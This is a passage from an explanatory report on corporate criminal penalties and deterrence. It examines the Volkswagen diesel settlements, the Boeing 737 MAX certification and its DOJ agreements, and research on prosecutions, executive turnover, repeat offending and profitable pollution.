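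In a second deal, in 2021, Volkswagen agreed to accept about €288 million for its own claims against its former managers and give up the right to sue them for more. Directors' and officers' insurers were to provide €270 million, Winterkorn €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million, with smaller sums from other former managers, according to ADVANT Beiten's *D&O and Dieselgate* (2026). The former managers were to pay about 6% of the settlement, which covered less than 1% of the company's losses.

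Volkswagen could never have recovered €33 billion from a few managers, but they could perhaps have paid more than they did. Winterkorn reportedly earned about €120 million before tax during his tenure, so his contribution would be roughly 9% of that. Stadler's contribution was about 1.4% of the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him, according to Knauth (2026), in *Automobilindustrie*. Volkswagen said he could not afford more.

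Shareholders approved the deal by a large majority in 2021, but investors' associations challenged the vote. In September 2025 Germany's highest civil court struck down the approval of the insurers' part. Volkswagen had not told shareholders beforehand that the deal also freed most other executives from liability, according to Insurance Journal's *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025). ADVANT Beiten says about 170 were released. The court sent the agreements with Winterkorn and Stadler back to a lower court because Volkswagen had not let shareholders ask about their assets, Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025) reported.

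In October 2026 the lower court, in Celle, ruled that the approval of Stadler's settlement was invalid. Shareholders had not been told how much of the claim his wealth could have covered, or told clearly enough that the supervisory board might not know either, Knauth reports. The board may have accepted €4.1 million as all he could afford without finding out what he owned. The ruling is not final, Volkswagen disputes it, and the court has yet to decide on Winterkorn.

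Volkswagen put the insurers' part of the settlement to a new vote in June 2026. The total had risen to €277.7 million because an insurer that refused to take part in 2021 had joined. An investors' association, the SdK, has challenged that vote as well. It argues that the large shareholders with seats on the supervisory board gain from a cheap settlement, since the deal also protects them and people connected with them from claims. If so, some of the people deciding how much the managers should pay had a reason to keep the amount low, but no court has ruled on the argument.

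### Conduct since 2015

Volkswagen's American plea agreement required it to accept an outside monitor for three years. In September 2020 the monitor, former deputy attorney general Larry Thompson, certified that the company had a programme reasonably designed to prevent and detect further violations of fraud and environmental law. Such a certificate describes rules and procedures, so it can't show what a supervisor would say today if an engine failed to meet its emissions limits.

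The repair of the old cars is more revealing, because Volkswagen had to choose between emissions and cost right after the scandal. In Europe the company removed the test-recognition software with an update that kept one of the main emissions controls fully active only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. Temperatures in Germany are below 15 °C for much of the year. In July 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that such a setting was itself a defeat device. It could be lawful only if it was needed to prevent sudden damage that would make driving dangerous, and even then not if it applied for most of the year.

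Volkswagen said the setting protected the engine, and Germany's vehicle regulator had approved the update. The setting was therefore very different from a secret program, and other carmakers used similar ones. But soon after the scandal broke, when Volkswagen already faced billions of dollars in possible American penalties, it chose a repair that left many cars polluting more in cold weather.

No one has found Volkswagen using test-recognition software in a new model since 2015. The penalties may be part of the reason, but cheating has also become harder. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass an emissions test on the road, using portable equipment like the West Virginia researchers used. Volkswagen has also stopped selling diesel cars in the United States, where its engineers had cheated because they couldn't meet the legal limit.

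## Did Boeing's settlements reach the people who shaped the 737 MAX?

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing later agreed to pay or spend about $3.7 billion under two deals with the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors charged only one employee, a pilot who had worked on training requirements, and a jury acquitted him.

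Unlike the Volkswagen engineers, who knew what their software was for, most of the people who shaped the MAX seem to have believed it was safe. Boeing admitted to the crime of misleading a regulator about a change to one of the plane's systems, but the employees accused of misleading the regulator had not designed or approved that change.

### One sensor

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It updated a 1960s design with larger engines in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, engineers added the *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS), software that could tilt the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

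The plane had two sensors that measured the *angle of attack*, roughly how steeply the wing meets the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, then push it down again after the pilots corrected it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

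Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the electrical power to the stabiliser. A crew did so on the Lion Air plane the day before it crashed, on the advice of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and a faulty sensor also set off several alarms that made the problem harder to recognise.

### Who approved the design

The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

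Teal told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. He and Leverkuhn also said they had not known about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, about the result, although no rule required it to.

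In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS to act on wrong data. The problem came up again in June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him. One engineer wrongly assured another that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty. A week later, participants in a review meeting saw no need for a redesign. Boeing told the committee that the engineers and pilots involved had judged that a crew could handle such a failure with familiar techniques.

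Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an air force tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick. The danger of relying on one sensor was therefore known, and fixing it was not hard.

These decisions resemble the ones at Macondo more than the ones at Volkswagen. The two managers with the authority to reject the design didn't know its main weaknesses, and the engineers who discussed those weaknesses judged them tolerable. Fear of a large fine might have led Teal to ask more questions, but it probably wouldn't have changed the minds of engineers who thought pilots could cope.

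### Avoiding simulator training

Boeing's managers had a clear financial incentive to avoid simulator training for the MAX. In December 2011, Boeing contractually promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so simulator training could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million for this customer alone. CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA* puts the cost at up to $1 million a plane, but the committee's figure of at least $1 million comes from a letter by Southwest.

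Teal called avoiding simulator training a "design objective", and this objective influenced how Boeing presented MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative, one of the Boeing employees who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, accepted this plan. The same year, managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led to simulator training.

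In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed that training on a computer would be enough, and later estimated that it took about two hours. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their part in this. It also gave Teal stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016 for keeping to the schedule. The options resemble the schedule bonus in the earlier hypothetical examples, although Teal might have approved the same design without them.

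Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But a separate timeline of the certification by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020) supports much of the committee's account. Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing failed to submit certification documents showing how much more powerful MCAS had become.

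However, FAA employees involved in the test flights knew about the change, while the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training did not, according to Courthouse News. The inspector general later concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that weak guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports.

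### Flying on after the first crash

The Lion Air plane crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Eight days later Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on how to deal with the failure, but it did not name MCAS. Boeing explained MCAS to them on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet and kill more than 2,900 people. It still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on new software. Assuming a fleet life of 30 years, that is an average of one crash every two years, or roughly a one-in-eight chance of a crash in the next three months. The true risk may have been lower, because airlines had not yet received many of the planes and pilots had been warned.

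The FAA made the final decision not to ground the plane. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the agency's steps after the crashes were consistent with its usual way of assessing risk. The fault may therefore lie in that method as much as in any one official's judgement.

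Boeing could have asked airlines to stop flying the MAX, but it argued that MCAS did not affect flight safety. In January 2019 a deputy to Elizabeth Pasztor, Boeing's vice president for safety, asked the FAA to require only that pilots read printed material about MCAS. The FAA warned on 1 March that this might not be enough. Nine days later the Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

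The threat of a penalty had the best chance of changing this choice. By then Boeing knew that MCAS had contributed to a fatal crash. A second crash would obviously be disastrous for the company, a much larger threat than a penalty, but that did not change the choice either.

### The 2021 settlement

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but suspended the charge under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing accepted responsibility for the conduct of two employees who prosecutors said had intentionally misled the FAA about the change to MCAS.

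The Justice Department's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021) announced a settlement of more than $2.5 billion. According to FlightGlobal, it consisted of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty was just under 10% of the total. Boeing would probably have had to compensate airlines for their grounded planes anyway, so the total overstates what the prosecution added.

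The criminal penalty also roughly equaled what Boeing would have owed Southwest on 244 planes if the FAA had required simulator training, so by Coffee's formula it was too small to deter unless detection was certain. The grounding, the compensation and the lost sales hurt Boeing more than the fine did, but the company would have suffered most of those losses without a prosecution.

PubKGroup reports that prosecutors did not require an independent monitor because they attributed the concealment to specific individuals and concluded that it was not widespread in the company. They also said that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. These findings may be right about the deception, but they don't cover the managers who made avoiding simulator training an objective, or who approved a more powerful MCAS without understanding it. As with BP's cost targets, it isn't obvious what crime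 those managers would have committed.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, dealt with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. He strongly opposed simulator training, writing to colleagues in March 2017 that "Boeing will not allow that to happen." On the morning that Leverkuhn and Teal approved the more powerful MCAS, he asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An official who did not know about the change agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the change.

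Prosecutors said he learned of it about eight months later. The Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* alleges that he then deliberately kept it from the FAA group, which deleted all mention of MCAS from its report on pilot training. At his trial in March 2022, prosecutors relied on his internal messages, including one in which he said he had unknowingly misled regulators. The message suggests that he made his earlier statements in good faith but later realised they were wrong.

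Forkner's lawyers said that Boeing's engineers never told him about the changes, and that Boeing and FAA officials were using him as a scapegoat. He did not testify, and the defence called one witness. The jury heard less than three days of testimony and took under two hours to acquit him on four counts of wire fraud.

The acquittal doesn't prove that Boeing's admission was false, since prosecutors had to convince the jury beyond reasonable doubt. But Boeing had good reason to accept an account that blamed two pilots and cleared its senior managers, whether or not that account was complete. Coffee expects companies to hand over the people responsible, but a company may instead hand over the people whose punishment harms it least. Even a conviction would have punished someone who had neither chosen the single sensor nor set the training objective.

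### What the people above Forkner lost

By the time of the first crash, Teal and Leverkuhn had moved to other senior jobs at Boeing. Teal became chief project engineer of the company's next large airliner, the 777X, in November 2017. Leverkuhn became a vice president in charge of engine supplies in July 2018 and retired in 2020. Prosecutors charged neither of them, and approving a poor design is not in itself a crime.

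Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive during both crashes, lost his job in December 2019. This was a real personal loss, but the criminal settlement came more than a year later, so it can't have been the cause. The board was responding to the crashes and the long grounding.

Boeing's directors settled a lawsuit over their oversight of safety for $237.5 million. Insurers paid all of it, so the directors paid nothing themselves. Boeing could not have reimbursed the directors because this was a derivative suit, but insurance could still cover the settlement.

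What Boeing's top leaders knew during the MAX's development is still in dispute. Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case* reports that Norwegian Air subsidiaries, which are suing Boeing for allegedly overstating the plane's safety, have asked a federal judge to order a former executive to testify about what those leaders were told.

### The door plug

In June 2018, months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, warned its general manager about pressure to build planes too fast. He wrote that he was hesitant about putting his own family on a Boeing plane. He later testified that he had suggested halting production, as the military would, and that the general manager had replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production. Prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 over the deception of the FAA,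 so they had little reason to deal with complaints like Pierson's.

On 5 January 2024 a *door plug*, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because of a manufacturing defect. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* that the deferred prosecution agreement then had two days left to run. Four months later the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement.

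The timing suggests that the accident prompted the decision, but the official reason, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, was that Boeing had failed to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. This failure is stronger evidence against specific deterrence than the door plug accident, which involved no proven fraud. Boeing had promised to build the programme as part of a $2.5 billion settlement to avoid prosecution, and three years later prosecutors concluded that it had not done so.

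### The second settlement

The breach allowed prosecutors to revive the original charge. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty rather than face a trial (Koenig and Richer, 2024). Judge Reed O'Connor, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, rejected the plea agreement that December, partly because of concerns about its terms for an independent monitor.

The Justice Department then dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Fortune (2025) reported that in May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would pay or invest more than $1.1 billion. About a fifth of that is a fine.

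| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes | No set sum | $455 million |
| Total | About $2.5 billion | About $1.1 billion |

The government argued that the agreement gave a quicker and possibly better result than a trial, which it might lose. Forkner's acquittal lends that worry some support. But Boeing, unlike Forkner, had confessed, and O'Connor saw no real danger that a jury would acquit the company. He also criticised the lack of an independent monitor, and wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". He still dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, because he believed he had no power to refuse merely over a disagreement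 with prosecutors about the public interest.

A trial might not have produced a much larger fine. The government told the appeals court that it had based its calculations on the maximum it believed it could obtain. But a conviction would have given Boeing a criminal record, and a judge could have put the company under supervision. Instead, breaking the first agreement cost Boeing another $1.1 billion, about 40% of which it spent on its own operations, and nobody was convicted.

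Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn both agreements. The Justice Department had negotiated the first without consulting them, and O'Connor had ruled that this violated their rights as crime victims. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit called their challenge to the first agreement premature. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), decided on 31 March, held that this challenge had become moot because the agreement stopped binding anyone once Boeing had breached it. The court also found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the second agreement, and that it had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. Cassell called the 2023 and 2026 rulings a "bait-and-switch".

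The court refused to rehear the case on 22 May, and its judgment took effect in June. In September 2026, payments from the $444.5 million fund were about to begin, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026). The fund is divided equally, at about $1.3 million for each person killed. The Justice Department can still prosecute Boeing on the original charge if the company breaches the new agreement, but the last breach was followed by this new agreement.

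### Decisions since the crashes

Boeing has redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. This removes the particular danger that caused the crashes, but the plane could hardly have returned to service without it, so the redesign is weak evidence about the effect of the fines.

After the door-plug failure, Boeing replaced its chief executive again and made bonuses depend more on safety and quality. The new bonuses could influence decisions more directly than a fine because they change what a manager gains by finishing on time. But Boeing introduced them three years after the first settlement, and the highly public accident is a more likely cause than that agreement, which was about to expire.

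There are also signs that pressure on Boeing's safety officials has continued. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Insurance Journal reported that in September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of safety violations, some connected with the door plug, and for interfering with the independence of safety officials. The proposed fine is about 1% of the criminal penalty Boeing paid in 2021.

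## Are these four companies typical?

BP, Purdue, Volkswagen and Boeing are famous because something went badly wrong at each. A company that responded to a fine by spending more on safety, and never had a disaster, would get less attention. So these four cases can't show how often penalties prevent harm.

An invented example shows how misleading such a sample can be. Suppose 1,000 companies could save money by skipping a safety check, and skipping it carries a 2% chance of a disaster. With no threat of a penalty, 200 of them skip it and four have disasters. Now suppose a heavy penalty leads 150 of those 200 to carry out the check. Fifty still skip it, and one has a disaster. The penalty has prevented three of the four disasters, but anyone who investigates the remaining one will find a company that the penalty failed to deter, just as they would if the penalty had no effect.

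Measuring the effect would require a count of every company that skipped the check, including the 49 that got away with it. Nobody has such a count for corporate crime. Several researchers have instead studied larger groups of companies, and most used a public registry of federal corporate prosecutions kept by the law professor Brandon Garrett and Jon Ashley. Their studies are better evidence than four famous cases, but most share a source, and they cover only companies prosecutors chose to pursue.

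### How often prosecutors charge individuals

The authorities treated the four companies more severely than most. American public companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2001 and 2018 paid about $80 million on average, according to Shirley's *Crime and Punishment* (2023). Volkswagen's American criminal fine was 35 times that average.

Prosecutors also charged at least one employee in all four cases, which is unusual. Between 2001 and 2014, they made 306 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements with companies, and charged individuals in connection with only 104 (34%). *Do Heads Roll?* (Garrett, Li and Rajgopal, 2018) gives this count, which is Garrett's, and adds that only 26 of the people charged were chief executives. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (Lund and Sarin, 2021) reports from the same research that most of the 414 defendants were low-level employees and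 that 31% received a prison sentence.

The comparison isn't exact, because BP, Purdue and Volkswagen pleaded guilty and Garrett's count covers only companies that avoided a conviction. But it suggests that the four cases, if anything, overstate how often criminal investigations of companies lead to charges against their employees.

### What happens to chief executives

A chief executive who is not charged may still lose pay or their job. Garrett and colleagues compared 109 large public companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2000 and 2014 with about 2,800 that prosecutors had not pursued. In the year of the settlement, 23% of the prosecuted companies changed their chief executive, about twice the normal rate. After adjusting for size, performance and other factors, the increase was about 11 percentage points. Most of the extra departures seem to have been dismissals.

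As a check, Garrett and colleagues gave each prosecuted company a randomly chosen false settlement date, and the increase disappeared. This makes it less likely that the prosecuted companies simply changed leaders more often than others. The check doesn't separate the effect of the prosecution from that of the scandal behind it, and they don't claim it does.

The study may also miss some departures that came before a settlement. Dennis Muilenburg left Boeing more than a year before its first settlement, and Martin Winterkorn left Volkswagen more than a year before its guilty plea. Turnover at the 109 companies was also somewhat high in the two years before the settlement, though not by enough to rule out chance.

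Garrett and colleagues found no sign that prosecuted companies cut their chief executives' total pay. They also report a spike in bonuses for chief executives who kept their jobs, but their tables give little support for this. The rise in bonuses was statistically significant only in a comparison confined to the prosecuted companies, and that comparison mixed chief executives who stayed with new and departing ones. Among companies that kept their chief executive, the estimated increase was small enough to be due to chance.

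The researchers had pay figures for 16 of the 25 chief executives who left in the settlement year. Their pay that year averaged $10.8 million, up from $6.0 million for the group a year earlier, probably because of severance.

A prosecution therefore seems to come with roughly one extra departure for every ten companies and little loss of pay for anyone else. Pay may hold steady because companies adjust it to offset fines, as in the model of Admati and colleagues, or because boards believe that their chief executives were not to blame. The data are consistent with both explanations.

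### How companies punish their own staff

Below the chief executive, companies do dismiss most of the offenders they identify. In *Who Pays for White-Collar Crime?*, Healy and Serafeim (2016) studied 667 companies that had recently caught an employee committing an economic crime, using an anonymous survey that the accounting firm PwC carried out among its clients worldwide in 2011. The companies dismissed the offender in 78% of cases, took legal action in 40% and told a regulator in only 17%.

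The odds of a more severe punishment were 45% lower for senior executives than for junior staff. Healy and Serafeim found that only senior men benefited. If companies were lenient because senior people are expensive to replace, senior women should have benefited as much. The leniency was also greater at companies that had uncovered many crimes, where a board trying to restore order would have had the most reason to make an example of someone senior. Healy and Serafeim conclude that executives' friendships and fear for their own reputations probably influenced some of the decisions.

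This pattern resembles Purdue's alleged dismissal of three field employees for a failure at headquarters. But most of the 667 companies faced a quite different problem from the four cases. Nearly four in five had detected theft or misuse of company assets, and at least half of the crimes directly cost the company less than $100,000. A company can easily dismiss an employee who steals from it, but the engineers who rigged Volkswagen's diesels were helping it sell cars.

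The survey results hint that this difference matters. Companies that had detected industrial espionage, which can benefit the employer, punished offenders less severely, and those that had detected theft punished them more severely. However, Healy and Serafeim found no clear difference for bribery or anti-competitive behaviour, which can also benefit the employer. They also knew only which kinds of crime each company had detected that year, not which kind the punished employee had committed.

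Executives may lose future pay as well as their jobs. Healy and Serafeim cite a study in which former executives of companies hit by scandal earned less than their peers years later, even if nobody had implicated them.

### Do punished companies offend again?

BP and Purdue both committed new crimes after earlier convictions, which puts them in a minority. Lund and Sarin identified 272 public companies that federal prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018, and 51 of them (19%) faced more than one case. In Shirley's sample, which leaves out foreign companies, the share was about 12%. Several of the best-known repeat offenders are foreign banks, such as HSBC and UBS.

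These figures probably understate how often companies reoffend, because a company that settled in 2017 had hardly any time to get caught again before the data ended, and prosecutors never learn of many offences. Still, the figures don't support the idea that large companies routinely treat a criminal case as a minor expense and carry on as before.

Lund and Sarin are more pessimistic, partly because repeat offenders' share of the cases rose from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011 and reached 50% in 2015. Some increase was inevitable, since a company prosecuted in 2015 had had more years to acquire a record than one prosecuted in 2002. Lund and Sarin argue that the jump was too sudden for this to explain it. But the sample averages only about 19 prosecutions a year, so four more cases involving repeat offenders could account for the rise from 7% to 28%.

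Lund and Sarin's other main finding is that repeat offenders are much larger than other offenders but pay less relative to their size. The average penalty was $256 million for repeat offenders and $122 million for companies with a single case. As a share of assets, the average was 0.22% for repeat offenders and 16.84% for the rest, nearly 80 times as high.

That comparison is probably misleading. It averages each company's percentage, so a tiny company with an enormous penalty can raise the average a lot. In an earlier draft, Lund and Sarin's *The Cost of Doing Business* (2020), the percentages vary so widely that one company with a penalty of 28 times its assets could account for most of the 16.84%. Dividing the average penalty by the average size of the companies makes the gap much smaller.

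| Penalty as a share of | Average of companies' percentages: one case | Average of companies' percentages: repeat offenders | Average penalty ÷ average size: one case | Average penalty ÷ average size: repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 16.84% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.04% |
| Revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.41% |
| Stock market value | 19.67% | 0.42% | 0.57% | 0.28% |

By the second method, repeat offenders still paid a smaller share of their assets, but many of them are banks, which have very large assets relative to their revenue. Repeat offenders paid about half as much as other offenders relative to market value, and almost as much relative to revenue. The largest companies do seem to receive proportionally lighter penalties, but the difference is far smaller than a factor of 80.

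Lund and Sarin's evidence that prosecutors don't get tougher with repeat offenders is more convincing. The average penalty was $223 million for a first case and $224 million for a second. Prosecutors required an outside monitor in 24% of first cases but only 4% of second cases. Similarly, the criminal fine in Boeing's 2025 agreement was the same as in its 2021 agreement.

None of this shows that low penalties cause companies to offend again. A bank with 200,000 employees has more people who might break the law than a company with 200, and prosecutors may prefer to pursue well-known names.

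### Deals compared with convictions

Shirley examined whether it matters how a case ends, using 212 settlements by American public companies. Some companies pleaded guilty, while others obtained a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement. Shirley followed each company's record after its first settlement, up to 2018.

Companies that received these agreements became less likely to face another federal prosecution or SEC action over their accounts, although critics often call the agreements a way to escape punishment. Shirley found no such drop in repeat prosecutions among companies that pleaded guilty. One plausible reason is that the agreements usually require changes to a company's controls, whereas a guilty plea often lets the company decide what to change.

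But the same companies became more likely to break federal, state and local regulations. The records don't give dates for those violations, so Shirley assumed that each happened two years before its case ended, and some may have come before the settlement. Shirley also cites Gallo and colleagues, who found that companies committed fewer regulatory violations while an outside monitor was watching them and more after the monitor left. If that is right, supervision changed their conduct more than the memory of the penalty did.

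Prosecutors choose which companies get an agreement and don't publish their reasons. They may offer agreements to companies they already expect to reform, and larger companies are more likely to get agreements. Shirley therefore describes the results as associations. The results weaken the claim that settlements never change anything, but they don't show that an agreement would have worked better than a conviction at any particular company.

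### More crime or better detection?

The number of prosecutions depends on prosecutors' actions as well as companies' conduct. *Building Better Compliance*, a published response to Lund and Sarin, points out that a year without enforcement could mean that every company obeyed the law, or that none did and nobody checked. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Vast Majority of Corporate Crimes Not Prosecuted and Not Punished*, millions of reports of wrongdoing lead to a modest number of referrals to prosecutors and very few convictions.

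Lund and Sarin tried to get around this by looking at reports of misconduct instead. They used three sources:

- reports in which banks told the Treasury about suspicious activity by their own insiders
- complaints by customers to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency
- tips from whistleblowers to the SEC

All three increased during the 2010s, while prosecutors were charging fewer companies and individuals but collecting larger fines.

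Lund and Sarin accept that some of the increase came from people becoming more willing to report. Banks had expanded their compliance departments after the financial crisis. The complaints bureau opened only in 2011, as did the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers up to 30% of what it recovers. But Lund and Sarin note that complaints about mortgages fell after 2016 while other kinds rose. If customers were merely getting used to the complaints system, all kinds should have risen.

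That reply only partly succeeds. Mortgage complaints may have fallen because fewer borrowers were behind on their payments, as Lund and Sarin acknowledge, and other complaints may still have risen mainly because more people knew where to send them. Even if financial crime did increase, fines grew larger and prosecutions fell over the same period, so we can't tell whether the fines were ineffective or the drop in prosecutions cancelled out their effect.

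Random inspections avoid most of these problems, because inspectors visit companies whether or not anyone has complained. About twenty years ago, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected several hundred randomly chosen sites for compliance with three important rules. *Building Better Compliance* reports that the share of sites breaking the rule ranged from about 35% for hazardous waste to slightly more than 60% for water pollution. Many of these violations may have been minor, but breaking the rules was clearly common, even among companies that would never make the news.

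### Pollution that pays

The fraud at Volkswagen and the blowout at BP cost those companies far more than they could have saved. Large violations of air pollution law, however, are usually profitable. In *Profiting from Pollution*, Atkinson studied civil cases under the Clean Air Act against factories, power plants and other fixed sources. On conservative assumptions, 36% of the violations, including almost every large one, were profitable even after the fine. Atkinson estimates that penalties would have to be four times greater to achieve the EPA's own aim of removing the economic benefit.

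A copper smelter in Hayden, Arizona, shows how breaking the rules can be profitable. Its owner, ASARCO, had been violating them since 2005. Under a 2015 settlement, it had to spend an estimated $150 million to comply, pay a $4.5 million penalty and spend $9 million on local projects such as paving a road, according to Atkinson. If complying would have cost the same in 2005 and ASARCO could earn 5% a year on the money, delaying the work for ten years was worth about $94 million, seven times the penalty and the projects combined.

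On the other hand, 64% of the violations were not profitable after the fine. Atkinson could study only violations that the EPA had caught, so the proportion of all violations that are profitable is probably higher than 36%.

Famous disasters therefore do seem to make misconduct look less profitable than it often is.

### Where enforcement was followed by change

The EPA gives persistent offenders a special status that brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. One plant with this status kept releasing pollutants illegally until it made two investments in pollution control and monitoring. It returned to normal supervision in 2013. Unlike a single large settlement, this pressure continues until the company fixes the problem.

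There is also evidence of lasting change across groups of companies. *Building Better Compliance* describes a study by Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton that compared how firms in several countries managed their environmental impact. They found that some kinds of contaminated discharge had fallen by 80 to 90%, mainly because of regulation rather than pressure from local communities or campaigners. That is a much bigger improvement than any in the studies of criminal settlements. But regulation includes permits, technical standards and inspections as well as fines, so it is hard to say how much the fines contributed.

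The same team found less reason to think that punishing one company influences others. Only about 40% of the managers they asked had heard of a specific EPA case against another company in their own state and industry. Those who knew most about the agency's cases were no more likely than others to say they had taken steps to improve compliance. The Deepwater Horizon and 737 MAX cases were much better known, so their effect on other companies may have been greater, but most penalties get little publicity.

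Sometimes a company changes without a large fine. In 2011 the investment firm Altor bought Norsk Gjenvinning, Norway's largest waste management company, and discovered theft, accounting fraud and illegal dumping of hazardous waste. Healy and Serafeim report that many employees had known. Nobody had acted, partly because a public scandal could have shut the company out of municipal contracts worth 35% of its sales for 12 years. The threat of a heavy penalty on the company thus helped keep the crimes secret, much as it may have at Volkswagen in 2014.

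The new owners replaced the chief executive, and their investigation led to the dismissal of more than half of the line managers. Some of those dismissed took valuable customers with them, and revenue fell at first. Over time, violations fell sharply and profits began to rise.

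## Do penalties on individuals change decisions more than penalties on companies?

Few studies have tested whether punishing the person who made a risky decision works better than fining the company. Their results are weaker and stranger than one would expect, given that a fine on the company often costs that person very little.

### An experiment with a shared fine

In *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*, Huo and Sooy ran an experiment with 369 people, mostly students of about 19, at a Canadian business school. Each group of three had a manager and a coworker at a firm, and an investor who owned it. The manager and the coworker first named the firm and worked on a quiz together, so that they would feel like a team. The manager then decided how much of the firm's $5 profit to hand over to the investor.

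The rules required the manager to hand over everything, but the regulator punished only managers who handed over less than 80%. Managers lost a quarter of whatever they kept, to represent the cost of hiding the money. A manager who kept the whole profit had a 50% chance of being audited and fined $2 or $5, depending on the group. In 68 groups only the manager would pay the fine, while in the other 55 the coworker would pay the same amount too.

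| Manager's choice | Manager's pay, including a $5 salary | Investor's pay | Share choosing this when only the manager risked a fine | Share choosing this when the coworker did too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over everything | $5.00 | $5.00 | 24% | 9% |
| Hand over 80% | $5.75 | $4.00 | 47% | 71% |
| Hand over nothing | $8.75, minus any fine | $0 | 29% | 20% |

Violations fell from 29% to 20% when the coworker was put at risk, but the drop could be due to chance. It was clearer that fewer managers did everything the rules called for and more did the minimum. Huo and Sooy think managers could tell themselves that handing over 80% was kind because it kept the coworker safe, and so they gave less thought to the investor. The managers' answers to a later questionnaire fit this explanation.

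Huo and Sooy conclude that penalties on firms may lower the quality of compliance, but their figures give little sign that the shared fine left investors worse off. Investors received an average of 66% of the profit when the coworker also risked being fined and 61% when only the manager did, a difference small enough to be chance.

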